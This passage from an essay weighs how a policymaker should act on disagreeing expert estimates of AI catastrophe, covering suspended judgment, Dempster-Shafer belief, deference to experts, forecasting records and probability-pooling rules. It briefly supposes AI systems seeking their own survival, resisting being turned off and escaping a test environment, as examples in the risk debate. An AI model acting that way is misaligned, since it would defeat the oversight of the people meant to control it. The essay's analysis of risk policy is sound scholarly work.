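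A researcher who follows Carter could still suspect that the risk is serious and campaign on that basis. A strict conciliationist might object that her suspicion rests on her own reading of the evidence, which she must set aside under Independence when she judges her opponents. Carter's account of action is also too simple for the minister's decision. Carter says that someone who has to act on either a claim or its denial should act on whichever they suspect is true instead of flipping a coin. That is good advice when both mistakes would be equally bad. But people who suspect that their house will never burn down still have good reason to insure it, and a minister who suspects that AI is safe may still have good reason to require a license.

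### Estimates too weak to guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a July 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor advise governments to disregard experts' probability estimates. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A minister who stops companies from openly releasing their models because of a 10 percent risk of extinction must be able to explain how that figure was reached.

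Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to justify an estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. The extinction of animals and the Industrial Revolution are poor substitutes because neither shows whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. Scientists can estimate the risk from giant asteroids by using a physical model to extrapolate from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable model of technology and politics. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". After months of trying to persuade one another in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent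 or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less.

A good record on other questions wouldn't show which of these people to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousand times over. Yet if the two forecast different events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster came out ahead on one standard score, and about a trillion on another. (If both answered the same questions, the first figure would drop to roughly a hundred thousand, which is still far too many to be practical.)

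They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They deliberately leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and should reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, in a reader comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name, asks whether the same uncertainty also weakens their case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and policies should also help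 if the risk turns out to be high. Englander is right, because calling a restriction unnecessary assumes some upper limit on the danger, and that assumption needs as much justification as the 10 percent estimate did.

Narayanan and Kapoor kept to their view of the estimates in a longer 2025 essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They declined to attach probabilities even to their own predictions, and they urged governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal of policy. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarizes their proposals, which include research on the harms AI causes in use and systems for monitoring risks.

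In 2026 a writer for Planned Obsolescence replied that AI may not leave enough time for this. The writer is very worried about AI but has some sympathy for the two critics. Courts throw out rumors even when they are good evidence, and scientists demand evidence strong enough to convince people who started out disagreeing. The writer thinks these standards are worth keeping because a government that relaxed them would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI well. But they take a long time to meet. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much the planet would warm from carbon dioxide released by human activity, 94 years before the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

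AI can advance before even a single experiment on it is finished. A randomized trial by the evaluation group METR found that the AI tools of early 2025 seemed to slow programmers down. Its experiment on tools from later that year broke down because participants who feared having to work without AI quit or switched tasks. The writer still hopes that scientists can agree on enough to support serious technical standards in time.

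This is a good reason not to wait for proof before acting, but it doesn't make anyone's probability estimate more reliable. A minister who accepts both points needs a way to take experts seriously while keeping track of how little the experts know.

### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) distinguishes randomness from ignorance. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) The roll of a die is random, but someone who hasn't seen what is on the faces is also ignorant. Lohn argues that AI catastrophe involves far more ignorance than randomness, and that a single probability conceals the difference.

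Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, and one has a star while the other two are blank. You know of only one star, so the evidence supports a confidence of 1/6 that a star will come up. All three unseen faces might also have stars, so the chance could be as high as 4/6. One of the three faces you have seen has a star, so a natural estimate of the probability is 1/3. Lohn calls 1/6 the Belief and 4/6 the Plausibility, which are technical terms from a branch of mathematics called Dempster-Shafer theory. Belief in this sense is a measure of supporting evidence, not a state of mind.

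An expert's position can then be written as three numbers that add up to one, [*C*, *N*, *I*]. *C* is certainty that the catastrophe will happen, *N* is certainty that it won't, and *I* is ignorance. For the die, where the event is rolling a star, the numbers are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is *C*, Plausibility is 1 − *N*, and Lohn calculates probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*), which leaves out ignorance.

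Suppose an expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.25. This could mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], in which case the expert has no ignorance, and Belief, Plausibility and probability are all 0.25. It could also mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], since 0.001/0.004 is also 0.25. An expert who means this has hardly any evidence that catastrophe will happen (Belief is 0.001) or that it won't (Plausibility is 0.997). The first expert is describing a well-understood gamble, while the second is describing a question that has barely been studied, and might reasonably tell the minister to pay for more research before trusting any figure.

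Lohn applies this to the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, using probabilities of 0.25 for the concerned group and 0.001 for the skeptics, which differ slightly from the figures given earlier. The groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, if the concerned group's position were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and the skeptics' were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. They would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe and differ only about the evidence against it and how much remains unknown. Nobody asked the forecasters questions that would show whether this is true. Lohn thinks their Beliefs more likely differed, given the arguments each group found persuasive.

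Converting the three numbers to a probability requires an assumption about the unknown part of the question. Lohn's formula assumes that it resembles the known part, which is reasonable when you have seen half of a die. For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the formula extrapolates from four thousandths of the whole and gives a probability of 0.25. An expert who split the unknown part evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe would give about 0.5. So the three numbers can't be recovered from a stated probability without knowing how the expert dealt with ignorance, which is a strong argument for asking about ignorance directly.

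Lohn also shows how to combine experts who disagree. Suppose one is 15 percent certain of catastrophe and another is 20 percent certain. If the remaining 85 and 80 percent represent ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, and their combined Belief in it is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32. If the remainder instead represents certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the conflict between them is the sum of each expert's certainty of catastrophe times the other's certainty against it, or 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29. Their agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and their agreement on no catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68.

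Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up what is left, so Belief becomes 0.03/0.71, or about 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which leaves Belief at 0.03 but raises Plausibility to 0.32. Lohn also considers an analyst who gives each expert's view only 30 percent weight and treats the other 70 percent as ignorance.

| What the rest of each expert's confidence means | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
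|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, with each expert 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, with each expert 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The same two opinions thus give a Belief from 0.03 to 0.32 and a Plausibility from 0.042 to 1. Both rules also assume that the experts are independent, but AI researchers who have read the same papers are not. Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, a method related to averaging, for such researchers.

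Lohn concedes that having several rules with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming, and that some cases produce paradoxes. Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and experts may be worse at estimating them than probabilities, which they have practiced more. Lohn defends them mainly as a better way to think and talk about risk, and recommends only that policymakers ask not just how probable an event is, but also how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would be useful to a minister even if nobody combined them.

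### Acting without a number

Suspending judgment doesn't settle what the minister should do about the license, and putting off the decision is itself a choice. Feldman himself compares such cases to reaching a fork that isn't on the map, where travelers on their way to an important meeting have to take one road or the other with no reason to believe the one they take is correct.

People can reach opposite policy conclusions from the same ignorance. Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments without reliable estimates should not restrict AI development. Lohn expects that great ignorance may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and lead to more aggressive policy. Each conclusion depends on a further view about whether supporters or opponents of restrictions have to prove their case, so neither follows from ignorance alone.

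Defenders of suspended judgment can reply that it still rules out policies that rest on a single confident number. Suppose society would lose 1,000 units of whatever it values in a catastrophe, and a safety measure would cut the risk by a tenth. The measure is worth 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40 units if the risk is 40 percent, but only 1 unit if the risk is 1 percent. A minister who can't choose between these figures should still adopt the measure if it costs half a unit, perhaps because it only requires companies to report accidents, and reject it if it costs 50. If it costs 10, advisers on either side have to show more than that one of the two risk estimates supports their position.

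That constrains both camps, but it leaves the measure that costs 10 units undecided, and a license for the most powerful models could easily be a measure of this kind. The wider the range of probabilities the minister takes seriously, the more policies will be left undecided. To decide on them, the minister would have to trust one camp more than the other, combine their figures, or adopt a rule for choosing when several probabilities are still plausible.

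## The case for deferring to one camp

A minister who can't tell whether the risk is 1 percent or 40 percent will leave some licensing decisions unmade. The minister could make them by deferring to one camp, which means adopting its opinion in place of their own. Similarly, an AI researcher in either camp could keep her estimate and treat the other camp as mistaken, if she has good reason to think the mistake isn't hers.

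### When an expert may stand firm

Conciliationists say that peers who disagree should move toward each other. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly defends a rival position, the total evidence view, which holds that people should believe whatever all their evidence supports, and that a peer's opinion is only part of that evidence. In one of his examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence supports a probability of 0.3 for some hypothesis, but two peers misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. They compare notes and split the difference at 0.8. Kelly finds it hard to believe that 0.8 is now reasonable, since both peers badly misjudged the original evidence, which should still lower their estimate.

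Conciliationists have two replies. The first is the case of a logician who thinks her proof works, and whose capable colleague checks it and agrees. Her confidence seems reasonable even though the proof contains a subtle error. The second is Christensen's point that responding correctly to a peer doesn't make up for misreading the other evidence. A man with five pets hears a bump in the night and irrationally concludes that there is an intruder. He searches upstairs, finds nobody and infers that the intruder is downstairs. He has drawn the right conclusion from the search, but his belief is still irrational because his initial conclusion was. Kelly's peers may be in the same position.

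Kelly once defended a stronger position with an argument he has since abandoned. Suppose a researcher correctly concludes from published tests that the risk exceeds 10 percent, and an equally able colleague concludes from the same tests that it doesn't. Kelly argued that their opinions cancel out and leave only the tests, which support the researcher's conclusion. But her evidence already included the fact that a competent person, herself, had reached that conclusion. If her colleague's dissent cancels that evidence, she has less support than before and should lose some confidence.

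Michael Titelbaum defends the same conclusion with a different argument. He holds that a mistake about what rationality requires is itself irrational. If the researcher read the tests correctly, believing that she misread them would be such a mistake, so no amount of misleading dissent can make her original opinion irrational. Conciliationists point to the restaurant bill case, in which most people think that the diner who got the sum right should lose confidence too.

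Brian Weatherson and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio also deny that misleading higher-order evidence defeats correct reasoning. Weatherson holds that what people ought to believe depends on their evidence, not on their opinion of how well they have judged it. A conciliationist can reply that people who have misread their evidence usually feel as sure as people who haven't, so this advice doesn't help anyone who needs it. Lasonen-Aarnio accepts that ignoring signs of one's own error is a bad habit, but thinks a well-founded belief can remain rational despite it. Conciliationists answer that a habit that generally leads people into error makes the resulting beliefs irrational, even when they happen to be right.

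Lackey thinks that how much a disagreement should change someone's mind depends on how strong their reasons were to begin with. If a colleague says that 2 + 2 does not equal 4, they should conclude that something is wrong with the colleague. Christensen doubts that strong prior reasons are enough. Suppose you check a friend's ticket in a million-ticket lottery and find that it lost, as you expected. The friend then checks it and says it won. You had excellent reasons for your belief, but you shouldn't dismiss the friend. In any case, nobody's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe is as secure as elementary arithmetic.

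Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* offers researchers a better defense. In its example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and many related questions, such as whether people have souls. Ann thinks Beth has been wrong about most of them, so she has no reason to regard Beth as a peer on abortion. AI researchers who disagree about catastrophe often also disagree about how fast AI will improve, whether it will develop goals of its own and whether engineers would notice. Each can see the other as often wrong about related questions.

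But Beth can say the same about Ann. If both set aside the disputed questions, as conciliationists would require, neither has much reason left to think the other a peer or to think herself the better judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to guessing which of two people is heavier. They almost certainly differ in weight, but someone who can't tell which is heavier should act much as if they weighed the same.

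### How an outsider can choose

Even if one of these defenses works, the minister would still have to find out which camp had read the evidence correctly. The philosopher John Hardwig thought laypeople can trust experts only blindly. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful and lists five kinds of evidence a layperson might use: the arguments experts give for their own views and against their rivals', agreement from other experts, assessments of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

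A layperson usually can't check an expert's technical premises or judge how strongly they support the conclusion. But Goldman thinks a layperson can sometimes see who is doing better in a debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never rebuts anything, the first probably knows more. This test needs care, because a well-coached witness can sound better informed than they are.

Counting heads is easier, but the result can mislead. A guru's thousand followers believe whatever the guru believes, so their agreement says nothing more about whether the guru is right. Goldman proves the point with probabilities. Let *H* be the claim that AI is dangerous, and let *X* and *Y* stand for two researchers' each believing it. Learning both opinions should multiply the minister's odds on *H* by

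[P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not-*H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not-*H*)].

The first ratio measures how strongly the first researcher's opinion counts as evidence, and the second measures how much the other researcher's opinion adds. Suppose the minister thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is dangerous, and the first researcher is twice as likely to believe this when it is true as when it is false. On learning that the first researcher believes it, the minister should rise to 18 percent. If the second researcher agrees, is equally reliable and worked independently, the minister should rise to 31 percent. If the second researcher just repeats what the first believes, the second ratio is 1 and the minister should stay at 18 percent.

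Even a second researcher who agrees with the first only 40 percent of the time adds no evidence if agreement is just as likely when the first is wrong as when the first is right. To add any, the second must have some chance of catching the first's errors, perhaps by running separate experiments or testing the argument against objections the first never considered.

In 2023, more than 300 AI scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. To decide how much weight to give their number, the minister would have to know how many had examined the arguments and how many had mainly trusted famous colleagues such as Geoffrey Hinton. The minister would also have to know how many of the researchers who dismiss the risk do so because everyone in their department does. Goldman would not side with creationists against evolutionary biologists even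 if the creationists were more numerous, because he thinks creationists depend more heavily on their opinion leaders.

Credentials don't settle the matter either. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, for research behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio warn about superintelligence, while LeCun dismisses the danger. A two-to-one majority among three close colleagues is a poor basis for deciding whether to license an industry.

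### Which expertise matters

Judging the risk of AI catastrophe takes expertise from several fields. Knowledge of machine learning helps in judging what future systems will be able to do, and safety research helps in judging whether they would pursue goals their makers didn't intend. People who study institutions may know more about whether companies and governments would react in time. Estimating the probability of catastrophe is a separate skill. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the AI researchers they surveyed are not known to have unusual skill at forecasting, and that experts in other subjects have often forecast badly. They still think AI researchers can improve a collective estimate that also draws on hardware trends, economic analysis and skilled forecasters.

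The choice of field may not matter much for predictions about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), about a panel that makes regular forecasts, reports no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. But opinions about catastrophe vary with what people work on. Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked respondents how far they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

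Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academics and only about ten were safety researchers. Many knew little about the ideas behind the concerned camp's arguments. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Fifty-eight percent had at most heard of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

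Respondents who knew these ideas were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. If so, the minister has a reason to defer to the concerned camp, since its members are more likely to know the research.

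But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. People who can define a rising sign probably take astrology more seriously than most, but that is no evidence for astrology. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship for people who want to work on AI safety, which built some of the link between knowledge and concern into the sample. The link was also weak in places. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in that view.

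Field also randomly assigned respondents to read one of four passages. Three warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. The warnings had no clear effect on opinion. That slightly favors self-selection as the explanation, although a few minutes' reading can't stand in for years of study. Not knowing a term may not be a sign of much ignorance anyway. Forty-three percent of the same experts had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, a standard idea in machine-learning theory, but that doesn't mean they don't understand machine learning.

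### Forecasting records

Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence, because anybody may later be able to answer a question that only experts can answer today. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day everyone there will know. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must have some special knowledge.

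The closest thing to a track record on existential risk comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. Overall, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

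| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

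On green technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. So the AI experts may have done better partly because specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and AI did progress rapidly.

More recent forecasts show the same pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares predictions with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries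 a million-dollar prize. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and they did so only slightly. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers found alarmist, was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described.

These results are a good reason to trust AI experts over superforecasters about how fast AI will improve. They are much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because someone who correctly predicts the speed of progress may still misjudge its consequences. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output so far. In the 2022 tournament, people who made more accurate short-run forecasts did not give higher or lower estimates of existential risk than everyone else. Even learning for certain that progress will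 be rapid would not move the minister far toward the concerned camp's view, since the institute's median expert in 2026, assuming rapid progress, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at only 10 percent.

The minister also cannot learn much by waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. Suppose the minister trusts two advisers equally. One puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the other at 0.12 percent, and both spread the risk evenly over the years. The first puts the chance that the next five years pass safely at 98.5 percent, and the second at 99.99 percent. If those years do pass safely, the minister's trust in the first adviser should fall from 50 percent to 49.6 percent. One of the tournament's next questions, which will be answered in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters put the chance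 at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent. The answer will be useful, but it will again mostly concern the speed of AI progress.

### Money, careers and friends

Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations, 38 percent reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with only 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The researchers needn't have lied, since interests can distort the judgment of sincere people too.

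Anyone who owns shares in an AI company has a reason to believe its products are safe. That makes warnings from people inside these companies more credible, especially from those who gave up a job there, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic. But a chief executive who says that AI could soon take over the internet is also advertising how powerful AI is, and expensive safety rules may hurt smaller rivals more than the company that proposes them. Company leaders also have the best recent record of forecasting the speed of AI progress, but they are among those with the most to gain from being believed.

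Members of the concerned camp have interests in the matter. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten joked about being "shocked" that people with careers in existential risk expect catastrophes more than superforecasters do. The reader suggested that these people either joined the field because they were worried or now have to "keep food on the table", but added that this was a little too cynical. Skeptics have interests too. A machine-learning researcher whose projects would need a license has a professional reason to think licenses are pointless.

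Social pressure is harder to see than financial interest. In the 2022 tournament, 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long promoted work on AI risk, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. People with the same friends and reading lists tend to make the same mistakes, and someone who leaves a camp may lose friends as well as a job. Skeptics face similar pressure where colleagues find talk of extinction embarrassing, and name-calling ("doomer", "accelerationist") makes it harder for anyone to change sides.

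Bias helps an outsider choose between experts only if one side clearly has more of it, and neither camp as a whole clearly does. In Field's survey, industry researchers were only slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, so the results don't suggest that working for a company makes a large difference. Individuals are easier to judge. A minister could reasonably give extra weight to a researcher with no shares in AI companies, no grants for safety work and a record of changing their mind.

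### Arguments and head counts

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that building superintelligent AI would kill everyone, advise people to study both sides' arguments rather than settle the question by counting experts. In *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, published on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the disagreement itself shows only how immature the field is. By contrast, practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that a global nuclear war risked catastrophe.

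In most fields, a science's immaturity is reassuring. Physicists who still argued about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near building an atomic bomb. But AI companies can make increasingly capable systems without understanding how they work. Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine physicists who could "grow" nuclear bombs in the same way. Two-thirds of the most decorated physicists warn that the bombs may give off enough radiation to kill distant civilians, and the rest call this ridiculous. It would be foolish to let the physicists grow bigger bombs just because they disagreed.

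This is a good reply to anyone who treats disagreement as a sign of safety. It gives less support to Yudkowsky and Soares's own conclusion, since confident predictions of doom are also suspect in an immature field. A minister who tries to judge the arguments will soon reach technical premises that laypeople can't check, but can still check whether each side answers the other. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that many skeptics dismiss the danger without offering much of a counterargument. One participant in the 2022 tournament complained at Astral Codex Ten that most of the concerned camp understood machine learning only superficially and hadn't engaged with serious criticism. A public debate with written replies would show which complaint is fairer.

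A skeptic could use Goldman's tests to argue for discounting the concerned camp. Its members chose to study the danger because they feared it, many of them belong to one community, and some would lose their jobs if the danger were imaginary. The skeptic could add a result from the 2022 tournament, which asked participants to make forecasts and to predict one another's. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted others' forecasts put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 0.4 percent, while the fifth who did so worst put it at 7 percent. Among experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 percent. If predicting other people's opinions requires understanding their arguments, the participants who understood the debate best were less worried than those who understood it least.

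A less flattering explanation for this result is that people tend to assume others think as they do. Since most participants gave low estimates, anyone with a low estimate could predict the others fairly well without understanding them. The rest of the skeptic's case is sound, but it only reduces the weight of the concerned camp's testimony. It gives no reason to trust people who have never studied the question, or superforecasters who have repeatedly underestimated AI.

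The minister can still defer on narrower questions, for example to AI experts about what systems will be able to do in two years, and to people who have run safety regulators about whether a new agency could keep up. On catastrophe itself, these tests could at most justify trusting one camp somewhat more than the other. A minister who had 60 percent trust in the concerned adviser and 40 percent in the skeptic would go beyond the evidence by adopting the concerned adviser's estimate outright, because that would ignore someone they think has a 40 percent chance of being right. They would need a way to combine the two estimates.

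## The case for averaging the camps' probabilities

A minister who partly trusts two advisers can pool their estimates into one probability. The simplest rule is to average them, which Weber says is also the standard interpretation of the equal weight view. Pooling can be useful even to a minister who isn't a conciliationist, because a single number can settle decisions that a range leaves open.

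Suppose the skeptical adviser puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent and the concerned adviser puts it at 25 percent, the figures Lohn uses for the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. Suppose also that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and that a precaution costing 1 unit would halve that loss. The precaution would save 50 units in a catastrophe, so its expected saving exceeds its cost when the probability of catastrophe is above 2 percent. The expected saving is 0.05 units by the skeptic's estimate and 12.5 units by the concerned adviser's.

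### From two estimates to one

Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the advisers' probabilities, with weights that add up to one. If estimates of 0.1 percent and 25 percent get equal weight, the pooled probability is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 25 = 12.55 percent.

A second rule takes the geometric mean of the odds instead. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the skeptic's odds are 1/999 and the concerned adviser's are 1/3. Their geometric mean is the square root of their product, √(1/999 × 1/3), or about 1/54.7, which corresponds to a probability of 1.8 percent. For a yes-or-no question, this rule is the same as the logarithmic pooling that Lohn suggests for experts who have read the same papers.

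Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose multiplying the odds without taking a root. If two peers give a claim probabilities *p* and *q*, both should move to

*pq* / [*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)].

A minister with no opinion can start from even odds and multiply by each adviser's odds. The result is 1 × 1/999 × 1/3 = 1/2997, a probability of about 0.03 percent.

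| Rule | Pooled probability | Average saving from the precaution, which costs 1 | Adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 12.6% | 6.3 | Yes |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.8% | 0.9 | No |
| Multiplying the odds | 0.03% | 0.02 | No |

The choice of rule therefore decides the policy in this case, but it wouldn't in every case. If a catastrophe cost 10,000 units, the threshold would fall to 0.02 percent and all three results would favor the precaution. If instead the precaution cost 10 units, the threshold would be 20 percent and none would favor it.

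### What each rule assumes about the evidence

Linear pooling is correct if one adviser has the right probability and the minister has no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a similar case, in which someone who knows nothing about a subject hears 1 percent from one expert and 10 percent from another and can't tell which to trust. For the minister, there is a 50 percent chance that the risk is 0.1 percent and a 50 percent chance that it is 25 percent, so the laws of probability give a risk of 12.55 percent. The AI dispute fits this description reasonably well if the camps' background assumptions are incompatible, so that one camp is roughly right and the other is badly wrong.

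The geometric mean is more natural if the advisers have read the same evidence and each has made some error in turning it into a number. If an adviser is as likely to overstate the odds tenfold as to understate them tenfold, for example, the best guess is the midpoint between the two estimates on a logarithmic scale, which is their geometric mean.

Multiplying odds suits people who have separate evidence. Easwaran and colleagues borrow an example from Christensen in which a doctor is 97 percent confident that a dosage is right and an equally qualified colleague, working independently, is 96 percent confident. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence to 96.5 percent, even though the colleague agrees. Multiplying their odds, about 32 to 1 and 24 to 1, raises it to 99.9 percent. Easwaran and colleagues call this synergy, and they are surely right that agreement between independent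 experts should make both more confident. According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), Franz Dietrich showed in 2010 that, for opinions about objective chances, the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. The 2024 paper itself shows that laypeople can sometimes use the rule to resolve disagreements between experts.

The rule is a poor fit for the minister's problem because, in its simplest form, it treats any probability below 50 percent as evidence against a claim. The skeptic alone would leave the minister at 0.1 percent, and adding the concerned adviser's alarming estimate of 25 percent would lower this to 0.03 percent. If ten advisers all said 25 percent, the minister would conclude that the risk was about 1 in 59,000.

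Easwaran and colleagues allow for a different break-even point, the probability both advisers started from before seeing their separate evidence. If they both started at 10 percent, the pooled estimate is 0.3 percent. If they started at 1 percent, it is 3.2 percent and the minister should adopt the precaution. A lower starting point gives a higher estimate because the concerned adviser must then have found stronger evidence to reach 25 percent. But the camps have never agreed on a starting point, so the minister would have to invent one.

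Multiplying odds also counts shared evidence more than once. Suppose you are 80 percent confident of something and two peers are each 60 percent confident. Multiplying all three odds takes you to 90 percent. If the two peers had already updated on each other's opinions, multiplying would take you to 95 percent, because it would count each of their opinions twice. AI researchers constantly read one another's work and argue with each other, so their estimates also share evidence.

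The two rules for odds both raise each adviser's odds to some power and multiply the results. The power is 1/2 for the geometric mean and 1 for simple multiplication. If the advisers share some of their evidence, the power should be somewhere in between, and 3/4 would give a probability of about 0.25 percent. No power in this range gives the minister a probability that reaches the 2 percent threshold.

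### What each rule keeps and loses

Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, examine which desirable properties each kind of rule has. The table covers the ones that matter most here.

| Property | Linear pooling | Geometric mean of odds | Multiplying the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result stays within the range of the experts' estimates | Yes | With two outcomes, but not always with more | No |
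| If all experts give an event the same probability, so does the pool | Yes | With two outcomes, but not always with more | No |
| Pooling before or after everyone learns the same fact gives the same result (external Bayesianity) | No, if the weights are fixed | Yes | Yes |
| If all experts consider two events independent, so does the pool | Rarely | Often | Often |

With more than two outcomes, geometric pooling can give different totals depending on how the outcomes are grouped, which is a serious problem for AI risk because people define catastrophe differently. Suppose one adviser gives extinction 9 percent and permanent disempowerment 1 percent, and the other gives extinction 1 percent and disempowerment 9, so both put the total risk at 10 percent. If the minister pools only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the geometric mean is 10 percent. If the minister pools the three outcomes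 separately and rescales them to add up to one, extinction and disempowerment get about 3.1 percent each, for a total risk of only 6.25 percent. Linear pooling gives 10 percent either way. Linear rules are the only ones that produce a single set of probabilities in which each event's probability depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event and always matches them when they agree.

The price is external Bayesianity, but Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that this is much of a loss. Suppose the concerned adviser gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system would escape its test environment this year, the skeptic gave 20 percent, and one escapes. If the minister updates the average in the standard way, by Bayes' rule, the concerned adviser's weight rises from 0.5 to

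(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75.

Even if neither adviser changes their estimate of catastrophe, the pooled risk rises from 12.6 to 18.8 percent. A minister who kept the weights equal would break Bayes' rule and would ignore that one adviser had just made the better forecast.

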